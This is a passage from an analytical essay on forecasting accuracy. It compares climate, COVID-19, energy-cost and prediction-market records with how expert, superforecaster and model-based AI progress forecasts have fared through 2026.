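| Response to forcing matched | 9 | 5 |
| Response to forcing did not match | 1 | 2 |

Ten projections therefore passed the first test and 14 passed the second. The five in the top right corner mostly had the wrong inputs. One is the best-known projection of the group, the "most plausible" scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. It predicted about 54% more warming than occurred, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than the best estimate of actual forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 shows that its warming per unit of forcing was about 21% too high, which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

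The method has limits. Hansen's model passed the second test under two scenarios but failed it under a third, although its physics was the same in all three. In the third scenario, forcing stopped growing after 2000, and the simple ratio does not work well when inputs are that far from reality. Correcting the inputs also helped some projections and hurt others, leaving the average accuracy score unchanged at 0.69, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change.

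Several climate models from the early 1970s got the temperature roughly right because two errors cancelled out. They assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to forcing at once, ignoring the heat that the ocean slowly absorbs, which made their response too strong. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. Anyone who had checked only the temperature would have had too much confidence in the models' structure.

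Four of the 17 projections were too warm and three too cool, and Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic bias in either direction. The record is less useful for judging combined forecasts. The average of many models became the UN climate panel's main projection only in 2007, and the ten years of data available for testing it were too few to support many conclusions. The projections are also not independent tests, since they all concern the same planet during overlapping decades.

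The early successes are still impressive, because extending a trend line would not have produced them. In the 1970s, many people thought the world had been cooling for decades, but the modelers used physics to predict warming.

### Epidemics: thousands of outcomes

Epidemiologists have tested ensembles much more often. A University of Massachusetts laboratory and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020, which collected many teams' forecasts of weekly deaths. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored forecasts from 28 models, made one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks and 55 locations. One of the 28 was an ensemble that combined the eligible submissions each week, and another was a baseline that projected deaths to stay at their latest level.

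The score penalised forecasts for missing the outcome and for giving wide intervals. By this measure, the ensemble's error was 39% lower than the baseline's. The best individual model's error was 37% lower, but nobody could have identified that model in advance. Nine models did no better than the baseline, different models led in different phases of the pandemic, and every model was the most accurate for some forecasts. The ensemble made the best forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time.

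The ensemble did worst when the trend changed. Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, and averaging did not remove this shared error. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. For one week in December 2020, 15 of the 26 other models gave better four-week forecasts than the ensemble.

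Accuracy also fell as forecasts looked further ahead. Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts, and for the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, the 20-week error was 2.9 to 4 times the one-week error. Those teams widened their intervals for later dates but still gave too little probability to a new rise in deaths, and the coverage of 95% intervals stayed level or declined as the horizon grew.

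A sister project, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, made projections 3 to 12 months ahead. Nobody could predict vaccination rates or new variants over such a period, so the organisers specified them. Most rounds had four scenarios, combining two values for each of two uncertain factors. Between four and nine teams ran their own models under all four. This resembles the climate comparisons in which every model receives the same emissions.

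*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) checked the scenarios and the models separately. The true value fell between the paired assumptions in 14 of the 19 pairs that the researchers could compare with later data. But in 7 of the 14 published rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The researchers therefore judged the models on the weeks and scenarios closest to what happened.

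For both projects, the table gives the share of outcomes that fell within the stated 95% intervals. It also gives how many times wider the intervals would have had to be to contain 95% of outcomes, assuming the errors followed a normal curve.

| Forecast | Ensemble coverage | Median model's coverage | Ensemble: widening needed | Median model: widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 1–4 weeks ahead | 90% | 78% | 1.2× | 1.6× |
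| Cases, months ahead | 79% | 40% | 1.6× | 3.7× |
| Hospital admissions, months ahead | 80% | 42% | 1.5× | 3.5× |
| Deaths, months ahead | 78% | 42% | 1.6× | 3.5× |

Outcomes that a typical model gave a 5% chance happened more than half the time. The ensemble, a linear pool without the highest and lowest values, corrected much but not all of this overconfidence. It did better than either the full linear pool or an average of quantiles. It was the most accurate forecast in 19 of 42 comparisons and among the top three in 39.

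Before the Delta wave of 2021, the assumed range for the variant's transmissibility included the true value, but the ensemble still missed the wave's size and timing. Vaccine protection faded faster than expected, the virus differed from earlier variants in other ways, and people changed their behaviour. Shared inputs cannot remove all structural uncertainty. In a later round, the average duration and lowest level of immunity were fixed, but some models still gave very different results depending on the exact path by which immunity faded.

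In 18 of the 42 comparisons, the ensemble's projections from the most realistic scenarios did not score best, so projections could score well despite less realistic assumptions. When cases, admissions or deaths were about to rise, the ensemble's median predicted a rise only 24% of the time, less often than random guessing among "up", "flat" and "down" would have.

### Energy: regular trends without much theory

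Forecasters of technology costs often use an *experience curve*, which assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage, the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = initial cost × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings)

In 2021, Meng and colleagues compared such curves with experts' forecasts of energy technology costs. The curves did better, according to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a paper on ways to forecast technologies with little history. Experts estimate future costs poorly, especially for new technologies, but they can reliably judge how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising. In 2024, Sievert and colleagues converted such judgements into learning rates. When they checked the method against the past costs of onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges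 overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

This favours asking experts narrower questions and using a model to combine their answers, as several AI forecasts do. But the model in this case is a relationship that researchers had already observed in many technologies, and no similar record of observations supports the equations that turn judgements about research taste into a date for superintelligence.

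Experience curves also have structural uncertainty. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, shows that defensible versions of the curve can give very different costs with the same learning rate. Versions can differ, for example, in whether makers of one design learn from the production of other designs. Suppose a new design has a learning rate of 20% and accounts for 1 of the 20 gigawatts built so far, and later for 16 of 40. If its makers learn only from their own production, that total has doubled four times and the cost has fallen by 59%. If they learn equally from everyone's production, the total has doubled once and the cost has fallen by 20%.

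Forecasters can also err in the same direction. *Clean technology cost projections* points out that many projections of clean energy costs have remained too pessimistic, particularly for solar panels and batteries. When most projections share such an error, the outcome can lie near the edge of their range or outside it, as with the oil models in Draper's example.

Even physicists, who have settled theory and can repeat measurements, have underestimated their errors. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff found in 1986 that the error bars on physical constants had been too narrow. Error bars cover only the errors that a laboratory knows how to estimate, so they leave out unnoticed faults in the apparatus.

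### A million questions on forecasting platforms

The largest test concerns forecasts by crowds rather than models. *The knowability of the future*, a 2026 study by Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues, covers about a million resolved questions from the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold and the forecasting platform Metaculus. Overall, events given a probability of p happened about p of the time. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a news report in Russian, adds that the forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. They later became more accurate mainly because participants got better at telling which events would happen.

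Although their overall record was good, the platforms overestimated the probability of events involving technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated it for elections. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, likewise found that calibration on Kalshi varied with the subject, the time remaining and the size of the trades. A good overall record is therefore weak evidence that a platform's probability for a particular AI milestone is accurate, and the bias on technology questions is some reason to expect that probability to be too high.

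Calibration also does not measure how much a forecast tells us. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, prefers the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the score has three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

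Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. Imagine a sports league without draws, where each team wins half its games. A forecaster who always gives 50% has a calibration error of 0, a resolution of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.25, for a score of 0.25. A second forecaster always says 0% or 100% and is wrong in 1% of games. This forecaster's calibration error is slightly worse, at 0.0001, but the resolution is 0.2401, so the score is 0.01.

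When Decker compared Brier scores, prediction markets consistently beat the other forecasts he had collected, except sports betting, which is itself a market. So the platforms' forecasts contain information. But this comparison cannot show whether the range of individual opinions contained the truth, because it uses only each platform's combined probability.

### What carries over to AI

In AI forecasting, predicting measurements such as METR's time horizons over the next year or two is a different problem from predicting a milestone such as transformative AI or a catastrophe.

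| Field | Outcomes | Time until feedback | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 17 projections of one warming trend | Decades | Well-tested physics |
| COVID-19, weeks ahead | About 17,000 possible forecasts per model | 1–4 weeks | Transmission understood, behaviour hard to predict |
| COVID-19, months ahead | 14 published rounds | 3–12 months | The same, with unknown new variants |
| Energy technology costs | A moderate number of technologies | Years to decades | An observed regularity |
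| Forecasting platforms | About a million questions | Hours to years | None required |
| AI measurements | A few dozen leading systems | Months | No agreed theory |
| Transformative AI or catastrophe | At most one | Years, or never | No agreed theory |

The Scenario Modeling Hub is the closest match for near-term AI measurements. In both cases something grows quickly, new versions keep appearing, and people respond to what they see. The Hub's scenarios lasted 22 weeks on average before an unexpected variant made them obsolete. A new training method could do the same to an AI scenario, though the 22-week figure does not apply to AI because variants and AI methods appear for different reasons. Epidemiologists also had an advantage that AI forecasters lack, since they knew how infections spread and were mostly unsure about the numbers and human behaviour.

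None of these fields resembles forecasting transformative AI. Climate projections look about as far ahead, but their success gives little support to long-range models in general. They succeeded because the physics held outside the range of past observations, and no one has shown that any equation for AI research does. Experience curves are closer to METR's trend, since neither regularity has been fully explained. However, researchers can test experience curves on many technologies, but they have only one history of AI against which to test METR's trend.

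The evidence that ensembles beat individual models applies only partly to AI risk. An average of probabilities always has a Brier score at least as good as the average score of its members, so someone who cannot tell which AI model is best can expect to score at least as well by averaging them as by picking one at random. The COVID-19 ensembles matched or beat the best individual models, but they did so over thousands of forecasts in which different models were wrong at different times. Errors have no chance to even out when a milestone arrives only once, and the AI models share data and authors, so their errors may coincide.

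Stated ranges were too narrow in most of these records, including some from fields with fast feedback and good theory. AI forecasters have neither, so they are probably no better at judging their own uncertainty. These records are a poor guide to how much they should widen their ranges, because the factors of 1.2 to 3.7 in the COVID-19 table come from particular models and horizons and varied threefold within a single disease.

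Hausfather and colleagues' way of separating inputs from structure could carry over more directly if AI modelers published the inputs they expect along with their predicted dates. Someone could later check whether computation and investment grew as the modelers assumed, and whether AI improved as much as the model predicted for the growth that occurred. This requires companies to disclose figures such as Anthropic's research compute, and it requires milestones precise enough to score. Open Philanthropy cites a prediction from 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which nobody can mark right or wrong without deciding how accurate a reliable forecast has to be.

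## How forecasts of AI have fared so far

The deadlines for many AI forecasts have now passed. Some events happened years earlier than forecasters expected, and most of the large errors came from underestimating how fast AI would improve.

### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts forecast results on AI benchmarks as well as the risk of extinction. The benchmarks included MATH, which contains competition mathematics problems; MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked how probable each group had considered the results that AI systems achieved.

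| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the probability of all four occurring would be 0.003% by the superforecasters' figures and 0.2% by the experts'. But better language models help with all four. If one advance was enough to produce every result, the joint probability could be as high as that of the least likely result, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The four results in the table may therefore reflect a single surprise.

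Weighting the groups by their record favours the experts, because each result was between 2.2 and 3.7 times as probable under their forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the groups start with equal weights and the results are independent, Bayes' rule gives the experts a weight of 98%. If only one result is counted, their weight is between 68% and 79%, depending on which one. In either case, the experts gain weight even though, on average, they gave these results only a one-in-four chance.

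Across all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic on the questions about climate technology, so underestimating AI was not part of a general caution about new technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

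Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the institute found no evidence that the median beat the algorithm.

Accuracy in the tournament had no reliable connection with views on long-term risk. The experts gave both the better AI forecasts and the higher estimate of extinction risk, but their better forecasts are little reason to trust their risk estimate more. Someone can predict benchmark scores well and still be wrong about whether a highly capable AI would kill anyone.

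### Eighteen months of forecasts

In June 2025 the institute began a monthly survey of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The best score at the time of the forecast was 19%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more.

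*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own as a panel member. It reports that AI reached 94% by September 2026.

| Forecast | Expected | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
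| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |

The FrontierMath scores are not all directly comparable. According to Digital Applied (2026), an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems, and scores rose across the board on the corrected version, so some of the jump to 94% may come from the correction. However, the 40% score at the end of 2025 came before the correction and was already above Todd's forecast for the end of 2026.

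The time-horizon forecasts were closer to measured progress than Todd suggests. He writes that most people expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI had reached this in April. The panel's report, from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May METR published an estimate for Claude Mythos Preview of 3 hours 6 minutes, above only the public's median, though more than seven months of the year remained.

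If the experts turn out to be wrong, the likely reason is a single parameter, the horizon's doubling time. The horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. To reach the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, it has to double about every seven months, which is METR's long-run rate. Doubling every four months, closer to the recent pace, would take it to about 6.4 hours. Todd forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought this was on track.

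The experts' median year for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, which implies a sharp slowdown. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 would mean a doubling time of about two and a half years or more, at least four times METR's long-run figure. The superforecasters' median year was 2028.

The forecasts for AI-assisted work were too low for a different reason, a faulty starting figure. Murphy and colleagues showed the panel a figure of 2% for November 2024, which the researchers who had measured it later revised to about 4.1%. Forecasters who expected 4% by the end of 2025 therefore expected the share to double. If the 5.7% comes from the same kind of measurement, the share actually grew by about 40%, so they overestimated the growth.

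Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects a score of 10% to rise only to 12% will guess far too low.

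### The Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this importance was about 2054, according to Todd.

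The researchers expected a wait of about 29 years, but the actual wait was 21 months. The survey question may have contributed to the error, since Grace and colleagues had found that a different question format could double the expected wait for a milestone. But half of 29 years would still have put the solution in about 2039. Navier–Stokes was also not the only success. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes how an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models solved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

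Other forecasts of apparently the same event are harder to score because they set additional conditions.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem of this rank | Median of about 2054 |
| Panel experts, August–September 2025 | AI solves or substantially helps to solve one, and the Clay Institute recognises the solution | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
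| 17 users of Metaculus | AI working independently solves one, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median of December 2035 |

The panel's figures are in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), and the last row is from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024).

The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that this rule nearly settled the 2027 question for him, which he gave 2%. The wait was seven years for the only Millennium Problem solved before 2026. A similar wait for Navier–Stokes would last until at least 2033, so the panel's 2027 and 2030 questions could both resolve as "no". An expert who gave 10% for 2027 would then get an excellent score, whether they chose the low number because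 they had read the rules or because they underestimated AI.

In their written explanations, some of the panel's low forecasters cited the two-year rule. Others argued that language models could not make the necessary conceptual breakthrough, which would require an entirely new design. That structural claim about AI was wrong, but a low forecast will get the same score whether it was based on that claim or on a careful reading of the rules.

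### Cotra's and Davidson's models

We can't yet check the dates that Cotra's Bio Anchors and Davidson's Full Takeoff Model gave for transformative AI and AGI, but we can compare some of the models' inputs and assumptions with what has happened since.

Davidson's original settings had effective compute growing 2.5-fold a year, which proved too slow. By 2024 it was growing about 12-fold a year, so each year brought as much growth as the model projected over 2.7 years.

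The estimated training requirement also looks too high. Davidson's original best guess implied that automating 1% of research tasks would take about 10³⁰ FLOP. The leading systems of late 2024 could probably automate at least that share with a thousandth as much training compute. Bio Anchors used the same distribution for the requirement, so this counts against Cotra's central estimate too. The evidence is weaker than for compute growth, because the share of research that AI could automate in 2024 is a matter of judgement.

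Bio Anchors and Davidson's model both correctly treated growing computation and better algorithms as the main causes of progress. Davidson's model also correctly included AI's help with its own development, which METR's November report identifies as the main cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Bio Anchors left this out, so it could not have predicted the acceleration even with corrected inputs.

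Both models predict when advanced AI will arrive from the effective compute of a single training run, and this structural assumption has held up less well. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company trained a model in 2025 with substantially more computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February. Yet AI improved quickly that year. Todd credits sources other than larger initial training runs, including reinforcement learning, more computation while a model is answering, and better software for running AI agents.

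Davidson's framework can count all of these as better algorithms, but it then needs a measure of ability to work out a system's effective compute. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* makes this point and calls the idea of training compute as a single quantity that determines ability "increasingly fraught".

Most of the error we can measure so far comes from inputs. Changing them alone moved the Full Takeoff Model's best-guess date for AGI by 12 years. The structural error in Bio Anchors could matter more as AI does more of the research.

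### AI 2027 and its successor

The AI Futures Project grades its *AI 2027* scenario by pace, where 100% means that events are keeping up with the scenario. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the group published the scenario in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that value in October. The increase took six months instead of two, a pace of about a third.

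In early 2026 the group put the overall pace at roughly 65%. It averaged the results within each category first, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computation. Averaging all 15 results directly would have given 75%, and their median was 84%.

OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, were 74.5%, behind the 85% the scenario predicted by mid-2025. The time horizon grew at 104% of the pace that the April 2025 model had predicted for a scenario of that speed. It had seemed to be at only 66% of the expected pace because the graph published with the scenario contained an error.

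By August 2026 the group's estimate had risen to 70–90%. Part of the rise may have come from the group dropping its mid-2025 benchmark predictions and late-2025 compute predictions from the list. Revenue was now far ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

In the first grading, AI's speed-up of software research was behind the scenario's schedule. In November, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues calculated that it was five months ahead. This was unlikely under the group's newer model. In August, even that model's most aggressive distribution, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November.

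One surprise doesn't refute a model, because even a perfect forecaster sees a 4% event once in 25 times. The estimated speed-up of 1.7 is also uncertain. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, METR's range for the overall pace implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.2 to 2.6. If the true speed-up was near 1.2, the model did much better than the 4% suggests.

### Errors that the spread did not show

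In August, the three AI Futures Project forecasters' median dates for an Automated Coder were up to 26 months apart. A reader who treated that gap as a measure of their uncertainty and took a linear pool of their model distributions would still have given the November speed-up a probability below 4%. All three distributions put it below 4%, and a linear pool is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the highest of the three probabilities, whatever the weights.

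The panel's time-horizon forecasts show the same problem. The median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public were within half an hour of each other. If the time horizon at the end of the year is near Todd's 6 hours, all three medians will have been at least two and a half hours too low.

Murphy and colleagues used a better measure than disagreement alone. For each question on which panel members gave a range, they combined everyone's distributions and applied the law of total variance. Differences between experts accounted for 51% of the variance and the experts' own uncertainty for 49%, so measuring only disagreement would have missed about half of the uncertainty the experts reported. But the total reflects the possibility of a shared error only to the extent that individual experts widened their ranges to allow for it.

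We may learn less from a long list of underestimates than we would expect, because Todd's questions mostly cover the same months and progress on one benchmark usually comes with progress on others. If AI development sped up once, in 2024, and forecasters were slow to believe it, that one mistake would explain most of the underestimates. It would not mean that forecasters will also underestimate progress over the next two years.

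### Forecasts that were accurate or too early

Some groups have forecast AI progress well. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, recruited mainly through an AI newsletter and social media, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
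| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of these forecasts were almost exact, two were too high and three were too low. Raising every benchmark forecast in response to the 2022 tournament would have made forecasts more accurate on Cybench and less accurate on SWE-bench.

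Measured in logarithms, 48% of the revenue error came from a wrong starting figure. The survey gave $4.7 billion, which used an old number for OpenAI, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold rather than the median forecast of 3.4-fold.

Company leaders, by contrast, tended to predict progress too early. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September and counted four as failures. Three of the failures came from company leaders: Dario Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk on AI being smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce that year. The ledger covers the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

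Counting hits and misses also hides how large the errors were. Todd estimates that things company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months, up to three times as long. The AI researchers' forecast for a Millennium Problem was too long by a factor of about 17. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested that his company might need only 12 to 18 months to solve one of the problems, which press reports later took to be Navier–Stokes. OpenAI produced a solution after about 20 months. Mayland gave Hassabis's statement the most weight in his forecast of 40% by 2030, which was twice the panel's median.

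Forecasts of modest economic effects have also held up. Todd writes that he and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and that none has occurred. Fast progress on benchmarks therefore does not show that forecasts of rapid economic change are right. The economic figures also do not count much against the Full Takeoff Model or GATE, in which the largest effects come only after AI can do a large share of all work. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. That forecast cannot be checked yet.

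The AI Futures Project has revised its own dates in both directions. It made them later during 2025, when events seemed to be falling behind *AI 2027*. In 2026 it made them earlier, and Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding moved from 2029 early in the year to November 2027 in August. If the new forecasts are right, the 2025 revisions were in the wrong direction, even though they followed the evidence available then. A forecaster who knows that the next revision will be towards earlier dates should make it immediately.

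### Takeoff and catastrophe

Nobody has yet scored a forecast of takeoff or of an AI catastrophe. Takeoff models mostly describe what happens after AI has automated coding or AI research, and no company has reached either point. The acceleration at Anthropic comes from the period before takeoff, so it cannot show whether the step from an Automated Coder to superintelligence takes one year or ten.

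The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The newer panel will also vote in 2030 on whether AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert sees a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but *A major flaw* points out that the survey asked what percentage of the panel would choose that description. An expert who expects 23% of colleagues to call progress rapid may be certain that most of them will not, so it would be a mistake to score the answer as a probability.

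Years without a catastrophe provide almost no information about how likely one is. In the adversarial project, the concerned group put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If that risk were the same every year, four years without a catastrophe would be about 99% likely under the concerned group's estimate and almost certain under the sceptics'. Those four years should therefore shift the odds between the two views by only about 1%.
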